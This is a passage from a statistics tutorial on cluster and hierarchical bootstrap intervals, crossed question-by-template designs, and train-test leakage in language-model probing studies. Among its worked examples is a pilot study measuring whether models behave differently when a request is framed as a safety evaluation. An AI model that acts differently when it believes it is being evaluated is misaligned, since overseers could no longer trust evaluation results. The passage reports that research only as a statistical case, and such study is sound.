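It is best to decide how to handle undefined draws before seeing the results. *MisleadQA* averages rates over six models and treats a draw's average as undefined if any model's rate is undefined in that draw. Averaging over only the remaining models would change the quantity being estimated from draw to draw. All 10,000 draws were valid for both of the paper's main comparisons.

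### Both arms of a comparison need the same draw

In a paired comparison, both conditions have to use the same drawn items. The steering example in the previous section had four questions, with mean probabilities of 0.55 without steering and 0.47 with it. If the researcher draws one set of four questions for each resample and computes both means from it, the difference has a bootstrap standard error of 0.025. If she draws separately for each condition, one condition can get easier questions than the other, and the standard error rises to 0.21.

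The simplest safeguard is to treat everything measured on an item as part of its cluster. *MisleadQA* applies each bootstrap draw of items to all models and conditions at once.

### Resampling in one stage or two

The hierarchical bootstrap adds a second stage, in which the researcher also draws observations with replacement within each drawn item. A method's name doesn't always identify which version a study used. *Post-Training Recipe, More Than Model Family, Shapes Multi-Agent LLM Conversational Behavior* (2026), for example, resamples pairings of models and then conversations within each pairing, but calls this a cluster bootstrap.

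Anglin compared the two versions in a simulation. The population was 2,000 people with 60 texts each. Every person had their own probability of being classified correctly, with a mean of 0.9 and a standard deviation of 0.1, which gives a ρ of about 0.1. Samples ranged from 5 to 50 people, with an average of either 3 or 30 texts per person. Anglin drew 1,000 samples of each size and measured the coverage of each 95% interval.

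With 20 people and about 30 texts each, coverage was 91.7% for the cluster bootstrap and 94.7% for the hierarchical bootstrap, both with the made-up person added. Without the made-up person, the cluster bootstrap's coverage stayed below 90% for any sample of fewer than 20 people. An interval that ignored the clustering covered the true value only about 65% of the time. With about 3 texts each, the cluster bootstrap with the made-up person was the better choice. Its coverage was close to 95%, while the hierarchical bootstrap's coverage was consistently above 95%, so the hierarchical intervals were wider than necessary.

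The variance formula from the previous section, $(\sigma^2/G)\,[\rho + (1-\rho)/m]$, explains both results. The term (1 − ρ)/m is the noise from having only m texts per person. This noise already contributes to the differences between the observed cluster means, so drawing whole clusters reproduces it. The second stage then adds (1 − ρ)(m − 1)/m² inside the bracket, which is nearly the same noise again. With ρ = 0.1 and 20 people, this double counting makes the hierarchical standard error about 20% too large at 3 texts per person but only 8% too large at 30, because there is less of this noise with more texts per person.

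The extra 8% of width helps offset an error in the percentile method. With 20 clusters, a 95% interval should extend 2.09 standard errors to each side instead of 1.96, which is 7% more, but the percentile method doesn't allow for this. The hierarchical bootstrap's good coverage at 30 texts therefore seems to come partly from two errors that cancel. With more clusters, the multiplier approaches 1.96 and the percentile method's omission stops mattering, but the double counting remains, so the errors no longer cancel.

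For the researcher's 50 questions with 8 prompts each and ρ = 0.5, the cluster bootstrap's standard error is about 1% too small and the hierarchical one about 4% too large, so either is adequate. Anglin recommends the cluster bootstrap for about 3 texts per person. With more texts per person, Anglin recommends a formula based on the effective sample size and adjusted for the number of people, or the hierarchical bootstrap for statistics that have no formula. All of this comes from one value of ρ and one level of performance, as the preprint acknowledges.

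### When there are few items

The cluster bootstrap has a built-in downward bias. It treats the G observed clusters as the whole population, so the variance it reproduces is the average squared deviation of the cluster means, with G in the denominator. An unbiased estimate of the population variance divides by G − 1. The bootstrap standard error of a mean over equal clusters is therefore too small by a factor of

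$$\sqrt{\frac{G-1}{G}}.$$

At G = 4 this factor is 0.87, a shortfall of 13%. In the example, the bootstrap gave 20.7 points, while the unbiased calculation gives 23.9. The shortfall is 5% at G = 10, 2.5% at G = 20 and 1% at G = 50. Multiplying the bootstrap result by the factor's inverse corrects it. *Cluster-Robust Inference*, a guide for economists by MacKinnon, Nielsen and Webb (2022), explains that the most widely used clustered standard error for regressions includes G/(G − 1) in its variance for this reason.

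The correction leaves two other problems. First, the usual multiplier is too small. If cluster means are roughly normal, an interval based on four clusters needs 3.18 standard errors on each side instead of 1.96. Together with the bias, this makes the usual interval a little over half as wide as it should be. Second, the tails are coarse. The 256 draws from the four questions produce only nine different accuracies. The 95% and 90% intervals both run from 25% to 100%, because their cut-offs fall on the same accuracies.

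Hou and Tang (2026), in *Many Solutions, One Answer*, used the cluster bootstrap for their intervals but ran into this problem in one part of their data. They gave language models logic puzzles with several correct solutions and studied which solution the models preferred. The puzzles with four solutions and those with six each came from 24 structural classes, and Hou and Tang resampled whole classes. But the 24 puzzles with two solutions were relabelled copies of only three classes, eight per class, and they judged three clusters too few for a bootstrap. With three clusters, one resample in nine contains the same class three times.

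They instead resampled the 24 relabelled puzzles individually and narrowed the claim, because the resulting intervals apply only to relabelled versions of these three classes. They also repeated the analysis without these puzzles. Every estimate whose interval had excluded zero kept its direction, and its interval still excluded zero, except for two small descriptive results for one model. This check is more informative than a three-cluster interval would have been, since it shows how little the findings depend on the doubtful part of the data.

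*Copying Before Suppression* (2026), a study of how language models change during training, uses prompts that share sentence templates. It resamples templates and then items, although it has only three or four groups of templates. Because these intervals are based on so few groups, it also reports intervals from resampling items alone and treats neither as definitive. Resampling templates first is stricter in principle, but with three groups that stage understates its part of the standard error by 18%.

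### The wild cluster bootstrap

Drawing items with replacement leaves some out of each draw, which hurts most when there are few. The wild cluster bootstrap keeps every item in every draw and randomises the residuals, the differences between the observed outcomes and a regression's predictions. The version that MacKinnon and colleagues recommend works as follows:

1. Fit the regression with the effect of interest fixed at zero, as the null hypothesis states, and compute the residuals.
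2. For each cluster, toss a coin. On heads keep all its residuals, and on tails reverse the sign of all of them.
3. Add the residuals back to the predictions to get new outcomes, refit the full regression and compute the t-statistic of the effect.
4. Repeat this many times. The p-value is the share of these t-statistics that are at least as large in absolute value as the original one.

All observations in a cluster share one coin toss, which preserves the correlations within the cluster. According to MacKinnon and colleagues, the ordinary cluster bootstrap applies to many more kinds of model, but the wild version typically performs better for regressions, the only models it applies to. They advise including the wild version among the methods used in most cases. They also describe a standard error based on leaving out one cluster at a time. In simulations, it has typically given the most reliable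 tests, though these are sometimes too conservative.

The main regression in *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026) has 22 clusters, one for each task given to the models. A wild cluster bootstrap with 4,999 draws raised the p-value of the main effect from 0.0002 to 0.0018. The usual formula had understated the p-value by a factor of nine, but the effect remained significant. A similar increase might have pushed a p-value of 0.02 above 0.05.

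With very few clusters, the wild bootstrap has too few sign patterns to produce a small p-value. G clusters allow 2^G patterns, and reversing all the signs gives the same absolute t-statistic. In the steering example, all four questions changed in the same direction. Only 2 of the 16 patterns match the original result, so the p-value is 0.125, however large the effect. The smallest possible p-value is 0.0625 with five clusters and 0.031 with six. *Wild Bootstrap Inference for Instrumental Variables Regressions with Weak and Few Clusters* (Wang and Zhang, 2022) finds the same thresholds for a more complicated type of regression, where its tests can detect effects at the 10% level with at least five informative clusters and at the 5% level with at least six.

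A significant result becomes possible with six clusters, but that doesn't guarantee that the test is reliable. MacKinnon and colleagues warn that tests with clustered data may reject a true null hypothesis far too often or, less commonly, far too rarely. No single minimum number of clusters prevents this, because reliability also depends on how evenly the information is spread across them. For example, if 49 questions have 8 prompts each, one has 400, and the prompts of a question always succeed or fail together, the average over prompts is only about as precise as an average over four equal clusters. The same problem arises with clusters of equal size when an effect depends on only a few items.

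The wild bootstrap can also fail. In *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), a study of students using AI for maths problems, the wild bootstrap p-values bunched near 1 in three subsets of the data, and the paper treats them as uninformative instead of counting them as support. For a yes-or-no outcome measured on 66 items, the procedure did not converge. The paper relied on randomization inference for that outcome, a method MacKinnon and colleagues also suggest for some cases where the wild bootstrap fails.

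### Twenty items and a rare outcome

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Measuring Evaluation-Context Divergence in Open-Weight LLMs*, a preprint they describe as a pilot, had 20 clusters of equal size and still got two very different p-values for one effect. They tested whether models behave differently when a request appears to be part of a safety evaluation. Each of 20 requests came in two wordings and three framings (an internal safety evaluation, a live user or a standalone request). Two versions of OLMo-3 7B, the base model and the one further trained to follow instructions, each answered every combination seven times, giving 84 answers per request and 1,680 in all.

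A logistic regression, a model for yes-or-no outcomes, was the main test of whether the further training had changed the effect of the evaluation framing. Its standard errors were clustered by request. The coefficient was 0.48 (p = 0.050) for refusals and −0.99 (p = 0.025) for harmful answers. The second result suggests that the training made the evaluation framing reduce harmful answers more.

Burnat and Davidson then ran the cluster bootstrap with 1,000 resamples. They kept all 84 answers with each request, gave each repeated request a new identifier and refitted the regression each time. The result for refusals changed little, with a studentized p-value of 0.062, but the p-value for harmful answers rose to 0.18.

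Only 48 of the trained model's 840 answers were harmful. They came from 8 of the 20 requests, and a single request produced 29 of them. About 36% of draws leave that request out, which removes most of the harmful answers that the coefficient depends on. When a draw has almost no harmful answers under one framing, the logistic regression coefficient moves towards minus infinity and the standard error becomes erratic. Burnat and Davidson excluded the 26 draws in which the fit failed completely. In the rest, the median standard error was 0.42, but a quarter of the values were above 0.73.

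They attribute the p-value of 0.18 to this instability and keep 0.025 as the primary result for harmful answers. The estimate was negative in 99.5% of draws, with a median of −1.07, so a percentile interval would lie below zero. Their explanation is plausible but incomplete. They blame a small fraction of draws, but a p-value of 0.18 means that about 175 of the 974 successful refits gave a studentized value at least as extreme as the original. The 0.025 isn't safe to rely on either, because its formula assumes many clusters and this outcome has fewer than 20 informative ones.

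The direction of the effect is therefore better supported than its significance. More answers to the same 20 requests would hardly help, because one request would still dominate. Burnat and Davidson plan a full study with 480 requests, which should settle the question if enough of them produce harmful answers.

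## Choosing what to resample when sources, items and templates all vary

In the running example, the researcher resamples her 50 questions and keeps the eight templates fixed. If several questions come from the same encyclopedia article, she could resample articles instead. She could also resample templates, since her eight are only a few of the wordings she could have used. Each choice gives a different interval around the same 75%, and the right one depends on what she claims.

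### The highest level that the claim covers

A useful rule is to resample the highest-level units that the researcher drew independently and that her claim generalises over. Resampling at a lower level ignores correlations within those units, and going higher treats fixed features of the study as if they were randomly drawn.

GSM-Symbolic, the maths benchmark that Długosz and colleagues re-analysed, shows how easy it is to resample at too low a level. Each template is a maths question with blanks for names and numbers, and each way of filling the blanks gives a variant. Qiu's preprint *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) points out that the benchmark's 250 templates come from only 100 original questions. Every question has a template at each of two difficulty levels, and half the questions also have one at a third. The data therefore have four nested levels, which from lowest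 to highest are attempts, variants, templates and questions.

Resampling individual variants instead of whole templates is a serious error. Qiu had a small maths model answer each variant 64 times and then drew many tests of 100 problems from the results. The test score had a standard deviation of 2.7 points when the problems came from 100 templates, and 9.2 points when they came from 10 templates with ten variants each. Intervals that treated the problems as independent were about equally wide in both cases. They contained the average score over the whole pool in 99% of the 100-template tests but only 51% of the 10-template tests.

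Treating templates as independent units is a subtler error, which Qiu made at first. Qiu wanted to estimate ρ on one part of the templates and check the resulting predictions on the rest, but divided the templates separately within each difficulty level. Most of the questions in the first part therefore reappeared in the second through a template at another level. Dividing by question instead hardly changed ρ for single attempts (0.73 to 0.74). For pass@16, the share of problems that the model solves at least once in 16 attempts, ρ fell from 0.42 to 0.28, and the coverage of corrected intervals for 10-template tests fell from 80% to 76%. Qiu notes that part of this change may be due to having fewer distinct questions for estimating ρ, 15 instead of about 35.

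Many rows also share a difficulty level, but it isn't a level to resample, because the benchmark includes all three difficulty levels and nobody uses it to make claims about a fourth. Qiu's experiment with MATH-500, another maths test, shows that such categories can be misleading. Its problems fall into 35 combinations of subject and difficulty. When each test took its problems from only 12 of these combinations, treating the combinations as clusters raised coverage from 58% to 95%, which looks like evidence of clustering. But when every test had the same mix of subjects and difficulties, ordinary intervals already had 99% coverage. The design effect formula fits any grouping that explains variance, so a good fit doesn't show that the grouping would vary in a repeat of the study.

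The correct level can also have too few units to resample, in which case resampling it can give worse coverage than ignoring the clustering. SWE-bench Verified, a test of programming ability, has 500 tasks from 12 code repositories. Qiu drew tests of 40 tasks from it and resampled whole repositories. Coverage was 91% with eight repositories, 53% with two and 0% with one, because resampling a single repository always returns the same tasks. Ignoring the repositories still gave 83% coverage in the one-repository case, since tasks from the same repository are only weakly correlated (ρ is about 0.04).

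Qiu estimates ρ from other data, such as earlier results on the same benchmark, and widens the ordinary interval by the square root of the design effect. For 10 templates with 10 variants each and a ρ of 0.74, the factor is $\sqrt{1 + 9 \times 0.74}$, or about 2.8. This raises the standard error from 3.4 points to 9.4, close to the true 9.2. Coverage rose to at least 93% for single attempts, compared with 85% for a bootstrap over the 10 templates. The method requires a value of ρ from a similar model on the same benchmark, and it was not enough for pass@16, the source of the 76% above.

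### Cluster counts that cannot be pooled

A paper may need different clusters for different measurements. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a single-author preprint, examines why training a model on bad advice about one topic can make it misbehave on others. It treats evaluation prompts as the units for most of its results, but identifies them in three ways:

| Measurement | What defines a cluster | Observations | Clusters |
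|---|---|---|---|
| Effect of the first training step | Prompt identifier, with the suffix for repeats removed | 195 | 75 |
| Interventions on activations | Identifier assigned to each test prompt | 2,100 | 83 |
| Effect of mixing training topics | Text of the prompt, after removing prompts on the training topics | 670 | 52 |

These counts cannot be added up, partly because removing the suffix puts paraphrases of a question in one cluster, while matching on the text puts them in separate clusters. A prompt may also appear in more than one set.

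One of the paper's conclusions depends on whether rows or prompts are treated as the units. The paper tested whether an effect was negligible, defined as within 0.4 standard deviations of zero. With the 195 rows as units, the interval ran from −0.334 to 0.139, which is inside those limits. But the rows come from only 75 prompts, an average of 2.6 per prompt. At that cluster size, a ρ of about 0.4 is enough to push the lower end of the interval past −0.4. The paper therefore claims only that it found no significant effect, which is weaker than claiming the effect is negligible.

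Resampling prompts also leaves the trained models unchanged, so the resulting interval doesn't account for variation between training runs. Several of the paper's results subtract one fine-tuned model's score from another's, and repeating the training would change both scores. The paper therefore adds a separate variance term, which it estimates from models trained more than once.

### Nested and crossed designs

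In a nested design, each lower unit belongs to only one higher unit. In GSM-Symbolic, each variant belongs to one template and each template to one question. Drawing a question therefore also draws its templates and their variants, so the ordinary cluster bootstrap is enough.

The researcher has a crossed design, because every question appears in every template. Her 400 scores form a grid with one row for each of the 50 questions and one column for each of the 8 templates. She cannot divide the grid into separate clusters that keep together all scores sharing a question or a template, because any such cluster would contain the whole grid.

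Suppose the score of question i in template t is the sum of an overall mean, an effect of the question, an effect of the template and a residual:

$$y_{it} = \mu + a_i + b_t + e_{it}.$$

If the effects are independent, the mean over I questions and T templates has variance

$$\text{Var}(\bar{y}) = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{item}}}{I} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{template}}}{T} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{residual}}}{IT}.$$

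Let the three components be 0.094, 0.010 and 0.084 in the example. They add up to 0.188, the variance of a right-or-wrong score with a mean of 0.75, and questions account for half of it, as before. The template component means that the probe's accuracy varies between templates with a standard deviation of 10 points. The formula gives

$$\frac{0.094}{50} + \frac{0.010}{8} + \frac{0.084}{400} = 0.00188 + 0.00125 + 0.00021 = 0.00334,$$

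and a standard error of 5.8 points. Templates contribute only 5% of the variance of a single score, but 37% of the variance of the mean, because there are so few of them.

Resampling questions alone leaves out this contribution. Every question has the same eight templates, so the average template effect is the same for each question and doesn't vary between draws. The remaining variance is (0.094 + 0.084/8)/50, which gives a standard error of about 4.6 points. The 95% interval is 66% to 84% if only the questions count as a sample, and 64% to 86% if the templates do too.

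The best layout changes as well:

| Layout | Prompts | Standard error, templates fixed (points) | Standard error, templates sampled (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 questions × 8 templates | 400 | 4.6 | 5.8 |
| 100 questions × 4 templates | 400 | 3.4 | 6.0 |
| 400 questions × 1 template | 400 | 2.1 | 10.2 |
| 50 questions × 16 templates | 800 | 4.5 | 5.1 |
| 100 questions × 8 templates | 800 | 3.2 | 4.8 |
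| 400 questions, each in one of 40 templates | 400 | 2.1 | 2.6 |

Using 400 questions in a single template looks excellent if she cares only about that template, but it is the worst layout for a claim about other wordings. With eight templates, the standard error cannot fall below 3.5 points, however many questions she adds. The last layout avoids both problems by using 40 templates, each with ten questions of its own. Its questions are also nested within templates, so she can simply resample templates, but she cannot compare two wordings of the same question.

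If the grid is complete, she can calculate the crossed standard error from simpler ones. Resampling questions gives a variance of 0.00209, and a similar calculation for templates gives (0.010 + 0.084/50)/8, or 0.00146. Both include the residual term of 0.00021, so she adds the two variances and subtracts that term once to get 0.00334, the same as before.

### Resampling rows and columns

This shortcut works for means. For an AUC or a fitted model, the researcher needs a way to resample the grid itself. Owen (2007), in *The Pigeonhole Bootstrap*, analysed a scheme that draws rows and columns separately. In her case it works as follows:

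1. Draw 50 questions with replacement.
2. Independently, draw 8 templates with replacement.
3. Keep the score at every intersection. If a question comes up twice and a template three times, the prompt they share counts six times.
4. Recompute the statistic, and repeat the whole procedure a few thousand times.

*Bootstrapping Data Arrays of Arbitrary Order* (Owen and Eckles, 2012) reports a proof by McCullagh (2000) that no method from a very broad class of resampling schemes gives an unbiased estimate of the variance of a crossed mean, even for a complete grid in which all questions are equally variable and so are all templates. The proof covers only resampling, so the variance-components calculation above is still unbiased for a complete grid. The practical question is how biased the available resampling schemes are.

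Owen had much larger and emptier grids in mind, such as Netflix's 100 million film ratings, where each viewer has rated only a few of the films. In the notation of the example, with N observations in total, the true variance of the mean is

$$\frac{1}{N}\left(\nu_{\text{item}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{item}} + \nu_{\text{template}}\,\sigma^2_{\text{template}} + \sigma^2_{\text{residual}}\right),$$

where $\nu_{\text{item}}$ is the average number of observations that share an observation's item, including itself, and $\nu_{\text{template}}$ is the same for templates. They are 8 and 50 in the researcher's grid. For the Netflix data, ν is about 646 for viewers and 56,200 for films. Resampling single observations replaces both by roughly 1, so it can understate the variance by a factor of thousands. The pigeonhole bootstrap replaces them by roughly ν + 2 and multiplies the residual variance by 3, which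 makes the result slightly too large when ν is large and the residual doesn't dominate.

In a complete grid, the extra 2 disappears and a different error takes its place. For the 50-by-8 example, Owen's exact formula gives an average bootstrap standard error of 5.9 points, compared with the true 5.8. The residual part of the variance is 2.7 times too large, because the noise in one score affects its question's mean, its template's mean and the score itself, and the scheme varies all three. The template part is too small by a factor of 7/8, the usual shortfall with eight clusters. The two errors largely cancel here, but they wouldn't with other variance components. To remove the bias, Owen also suggests subtracting twice the variance estimated by a bootstrap that resamples single observations. This makes sense for sparse data, but in the researcher's complete grid it would overcorrect, giving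 a standard error of about 5.1 points.

Owen and Eckles replace the draws with random weights. Each question and each template gets an independent weight with mean 1 and variance 1, and each prompt's weight is the product of its question and template weights. In the simplest version, a coin toss gives each question and template a weight of 0 or 2. The method is convenient for very large datasets and extends to more than two factors. With two factors, the estimated variance is at most about three times too large, and it gets close to that limit only when nearly all the variation is residual. Adding a third factor, such as the language model, raises the multiplier on the residual from 3 to 7, but this three-way residual is usually a small part of the total variance as long as each question, template and model contributes many observations.

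### Are the templates fixed or a sample?

The choice between 4.6 and 5.8 points is a version of an old dispute. In 1973, the psychologist Herbert Clark described the language-as-fixed-effect fallacy. He criticized experiments that tested many people on a small set of words, for example to find out whether people process nouns faster than verbs. The usual analysis treated only the people as a sample, so a significant result meant that new people would probably show the same difference on the same words. Clark argued that the test should treat both people and words as samples.

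One test he recommended combines the F statistic from an analysis by people, $F_1$, with the one from an analysis by words, $F_2$:

$$\min F' = \frac{F_1 F_2}{F_1 + F_2}.$$

When each F is a squared estimate divided by its squared standard error, this is the same as adding the two squared standard errors. In the researcher's grid, standard errors of 4.6 points for questions and 3.8 for templates combine to 6.0, slightly above the true 5.8 because the sum includes the residual variance twice.

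Clark's argument applies directly to templates. The claim "Layer 12 encodes truth" is not limited to eight particular templates, and another researcher testing it would probably write her own. If the probe's accuracy depends on wording, her different templates will change the result, and an interval based only on questions does not account for that variation.

The argument for treating templates as fixed is that they aren't a random sample. The researcher wrote eight sentences that seemed natural to her, so an interval for "new templates" has no clearly defined population, and eight templates are too few to estimate the variance between templates well. In some studies, the templates are also the subject of the claim. To test whether negation makes the probe less accurate, she has to compare the negated template with the plain one, and averaging over templates would hide the difference.

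These objections have some force, but they don't justify making the broad claim with the narrow interval. If she treats the templates as fixed, she can say that the probe gets about 75% right on new questions in these eight templates, give or take 9 points. If she treats them as sampled, she can say the same about new questions in new templates of a similar kind, give or take 11. Her questions also lack a defined population, and she probably didn't draw them at random either, but few people conclude from this that questions should be treated as fixed.

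When the set of templates is finite, the researcher can count only part of the template variance. Qiu's formulas multiply the between-source variance by 1 − t/T, where t is the number of sources the study uses and T is the number in the pool. Leaving out such corrections caused errors of 13% to 35% in the predicted increase in the standard deviation. If a software product uses 16 prompt templates and the researcher tests a random eight, half of the template variance remains and her standard error is 5.2 points. If she tests all 16, none of it remains, which is equivalent to treating templates as fixed. Treating them as a sample from an unlimited pool keeps all of it.

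For a general claim about a model's internals, treating the templates as a sample is the better default. The interval is probably still too narrow, because eight sentences by one author are likely to be more alike than sentences by different people. Reporting the accuracy for each template requires no extra experiments and lets readers judge the variation themselves.

### How much wording changes a circuit

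The best interpretability evidence on the size of the template component comes from circuit discovery. A circuit is a set of connections inside a network that researchers take to be responsible for a task. To find one, they typically estimate how much the output changes when they patch each connection, average these effects over many prompts and keep the connections with the largest averages. To compare two circuits, they use the Jaccard index, the number of connections in both circuits divided by the number in at least one. Two circuits of 20 connections that share 15 have an index of 15/25, or 0.6.

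Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, repeated circuit discovery on altered versions of the same data. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three standard tasks, such as choosing a verb that agrees with its subject. The average Jaccard index between circuits was 0.56 across 100 bootstrap resamples of the prompts, 0.80 when the prompts were paraphrased, and 0.79 when new datasets of the same type were generated. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable if its index under bootstrap resampling is above 0.8.

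These figures suggest but don't establish that wording matters less than the choice of prompts. Méloux and colleagues didn't paraphrase the verb-agreement task, so the averages cover different sets of tasks. Each of their circuits is also an average over a whole dataset, and that average can be stable even if the model processes different wordings differently.

In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) identified a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts written in several templates. For verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates fell into two groups. Circuits overlapped substantially within each group but shared almost no connections across groups. Circuits also depended on the template in the two other tasks they tested and in a second model, Pythia-160M.

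The two studies are compatible. If half the prompts use one set of connections and half use another, averaging over all prompts will give much the same mixture every time, although no single prompt uses all of it. A high Jaccard index for the averaged circuit therefore doesn't show that the model has one circuit for the task. Eight templates from two such groups are also not eight independent draws, and by the rule above, the researcher should resample the groups if her claim extends to new ones. Two groups are far too few for that, so reporting them separately would be better.

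Wu and colleagues use their results to argue for the sampled reading. They doubt that researchers can find a complete circuit for a task, or predict how an intervention will behave in an untested template, because people can express a task in practically unlimited ways. In one of their examples, on another prompt, patching a circuit that should have favoured plural verbs made the model favour singular ones. They contrast their position with that of Franco and colleagues (2026), who propose studying circuits one template at a time. This is the fixed reading, which gives up the general claim for a more precise one. Both groups agree that circuits depend on templates, but they disagree about whether a result for a single template is a satisfactory goal.

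Wu and colleagues tested sparse models, which are trained to use fewer connections. Circuits for different templates overlapped more in these models, but so did circuits for different tasks. The extra overlap may therefore mean only that the models use the same parts for more purposes, not that they reuse one circuit for all templates.

### Reporting both intervals

*Copying Before Suppression*, the study of how language models change during training, shows how the choice of reading affects specific results. It uses sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", which should continue with "Mary". Early in training, Pythia models prefer the repeated name, "John". The study attributes this partly to a set of attention heads (components that move information between words) that copy the repeated name to the output.

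In one test, the researchers replaced what these heads read at the name's first mention with the corresponding values from a prompt that had a different name there. They then measured how far the correct name's lead over two competing names increased:

| Model | Increase | 95% interval, resampling items | 95% interval, resampling templates, then items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M, trained separately | 0.412 | 0.370 to 0.455 | 0.313 to 0.518 |
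| 160M, official | 0.972 | 0.898 to 1.047 | 0.806 to 1.137 |
| 410M, official | 0.596 | 0.542 to 0.650 | 0.436 to 0.742 |
| 1B, official | 0.212 | 0.179 to 0.248 | 0.128 to 0.315 |

Resampling templates makes the intervals 2.2 to 2.8 times as wide. Because the comparison is paired, the extra width suggests that the size of the effect itself depends on the template. Even so, every interval is well above zero, so the conclusion that these heads copy names holds whether or not templates are resampled.

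Another test, which had only three or four templates, gave a less clear result. The researchers replaced the heads' outputs with their averages over prompts in which no name is repeated. With items as the resampling unit, the correct name's lead increased significantly in all four models. With templates resampled first, the intervals for the separately trained model (−0.07 to 0.29) and the 1B model (−0.06 to 0.40) both included zero. The 1B result therefore supports the claim that replacing the heads' outputs helps in these three templates, but not that it would help in others, which only a study with more templates could test.

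## How related observations leak between training and test data

Changing the resampling unit cannot correct an inflated score. If the researcher divides her 400 prompts into five folds at random and trains a probe on them, the probe can succeed by recognising questions that also appear in the training folds. This is called leakage because information about the test data has reached the training data. Leakage can also lower the score, depending on the labels.

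### Why the score can rise or fall

In a simple example, four questions have two prompts each, and each activation has only four numbers, one for each question. Both prompts of question A give (1, 0, 0, 0), both prompts of question B give (0, 1, 0, 0), and so on. These activations identify only the question, so the accuracy on new questions is 50%.

The researcher trains on the first prompt of each question and tests on the second. The training prompts for questions A and B are true and those for C and D are false, so the difference-in-means direction is (½, ½, −½, −½). A positive score means "true".

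| Question | Training label | Test score | If the test label is the same | If the test label is the opposite |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | true | +½ | right | wrong |
| B | true | +½ | right | wrong |
| C | false | −½ | right | wrong |
| D | false | −½ | right | wrong |

The probe's accuracy is 100% if both prompts for a question have the same label and 0% if they have opposite labels. If she instead trains on both prompts for A and C and tests on B and D, every test score is zero, so the probe can only guess.

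Opposite labels are common because many studies pair a true and a false version of each item. A random five-fold split puts a test row's partner in the training set about 80% of the time. A probe that only recognises items would therefore score about 90% on pairs with shared labels and 10% on pairs with opposite labels. Larger groups can also push the score below chance. If each question had four true and four false prompts, a true test prompt would share its question with three other true prompts and four false ones, and the same probe would score about 24%.

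A formula covers all these cases. Let $y_k$ be +1 for a true training prompt and −1 for a false one, and measure activations from their overall mean. With n training prompts, half of them true, the difference-in-means direction gives a test activation h the score

$$v \cdot h = \frac{2}{n}\sum_k y_k\,(h_k \cdot h).$$

Each training prompt moves the test prompt's score towards the training prompt's label in proportion to how similar the two prompts are, and prompts for the same question are usually the most similar. Logistic regression with the usual penalty on squared weights scores test prompts in the same way, except that training prompts it fits poorly have more influence.

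Now suppose that each activation is the sum of a question part $u_i$ and a label part $y\,d$, and that the parts for different questions are at right angles to each other and to d. The score becomes

$$2\left(y\,\|d\|^2 + \frac{S}{n}\,\|u_i\|^2\right),$$

where S is the sum of the labels of the test prompt's siblings in the training set. The first term is what the probe has learned about truth and the second is the leak. With a single sibling of the opposite label, the probe gets the prompt wrong whenever $\|u_i\|^2/n$ is larger than $\|d\|^2$.

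The leak can easily be larger than the contribution from truth. If the researcher rescales each of the 4,096 numbers to a standard deviation of 1, the squared length of an activation averages about 4,096. If most of this comes from the question and there are 320 training prompts, each sibling contributes about 4,096/320 = 12.8. If truth shifts every number by 0.05 standard deviations, its contribution, $\|d\|^2$, is only 10.2. One sibling with the opposite label would then be enough to reverse the prediction. Five or six siblings with the same label would contribute about seven times as much as truth does.

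### One mistake, two opposite errors

Kirin (2026), in *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*, reports that the same mistake raised one result and lowered another. The third version of this single-author preprint, dated November 2026, corrects the first two. The data are pairs of replies to the same request, one of which a person preferred. Kirin trained linear probes to identify the preferred reply from the activations of Ouro-2.6B-Thinking, a model that runs its layers four times per token. Each run is called a loop.

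The relational probe classifies the difference Δ between the activations for the preferred and the rejected reply. In the first version, each pair supplied two rows, Δ with one label and −Δ with the other, and Kirin split the rows randomly between training and test data. Many test rows were therefore exact negatives of training rows. Because the probe has no intercept, whenever it classified Δ correctly in training, it always classified −Δ correctly in the test. This leak raised the probe's test accuracy, which was 84.5%.

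The single-response probe labels each reply as preferred or rejected from that reply alone. For 74% of the test replies, the training set contained the other reply to the same request, with the same preceding conversation and the opposite label. The probe's accuracy over all test replies was 21.75%. If it scored about 55% on test replies whose other reply was not in the training set, it must have scored about 10% on the rest.

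When Kirin kept both replies of a pair on the same side of the split, the relational probe fell to 61.5% and the single-response probe rose to 54.9%. Other changes contributed to these figures:

| Version | Split | Loops read | Long conversations | Relational probe | Single-response probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | by row | last (relational probe) | no record | 84.5% | 21.75% |
| 2 | by pair | all four | end cut off | 56.5% | 54.2% |
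| 3 | by pair | all four | end kept | 60.6% | 54.3% |
| 3 | by pair | last | end kept | 61.5% | 54.9% |

In version 2, cutting off the end of long conversations removed the final replies, the only part that differs within a pair. This and a few duplicate texts made 649 of the 8,000 test pairs identical, and Kirin had counted each of these ties as an error. Giving them half credit accounts for the whole rise from 56.5% to 60.6%. Comparing version 1 with version 2 would therefore overstate the relational probe's leak, putting it at 28 points. The last-loop figures differ by 23 points, but the split isn't the only cause of that difference. Version 1's 84.5% came from 1,000 examples, while version 3 used 32,000 training pairs, and more training data makes it harder for a probe to memorise. For the single-response probe, the later corrections changed the result by less than a point, so the split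 probably explains nearly all of the rise.

The first version presented the 63-point gap between the probes as evidence that the model stores preference as a comparison between replies. In version 3, Kirin used both probes to rank the same pairs, and the gap was 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from −0.2 to 1.7. A linear probe couldn't have settled the question anyway, because its score for the difference between two replies is one reply's score minus the other's.

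The 22% accuracy should have been a warning. With balanced labels, a probe with no information about them scores about 50%, so a score this low means its predictions are related to the labels, but in reverse. Related rows with opposite labels are one of the first things to check for when this happens.

### Wrong conclusions about layers and detectors

A leak can also change which layer or method looks best. *Decomposition-Induced Context-Memory Conflict* (Yen, 2026), a single-author preprint, describes an example from its own analysis. Yen trained a probe to detect when a text contradicts what the model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, learned in training. The probe's training data came from NQ-Swap, which replaces the correct answer in a passage with a different name. Each example supplied one version with a conflict and one without, so the two were nearly identical but had opposite labels. At layer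 8, the probe's accuracy was 24.4% when Yen split the rows at random and 56% when Yen kept both versions of an example on the same side of the split.

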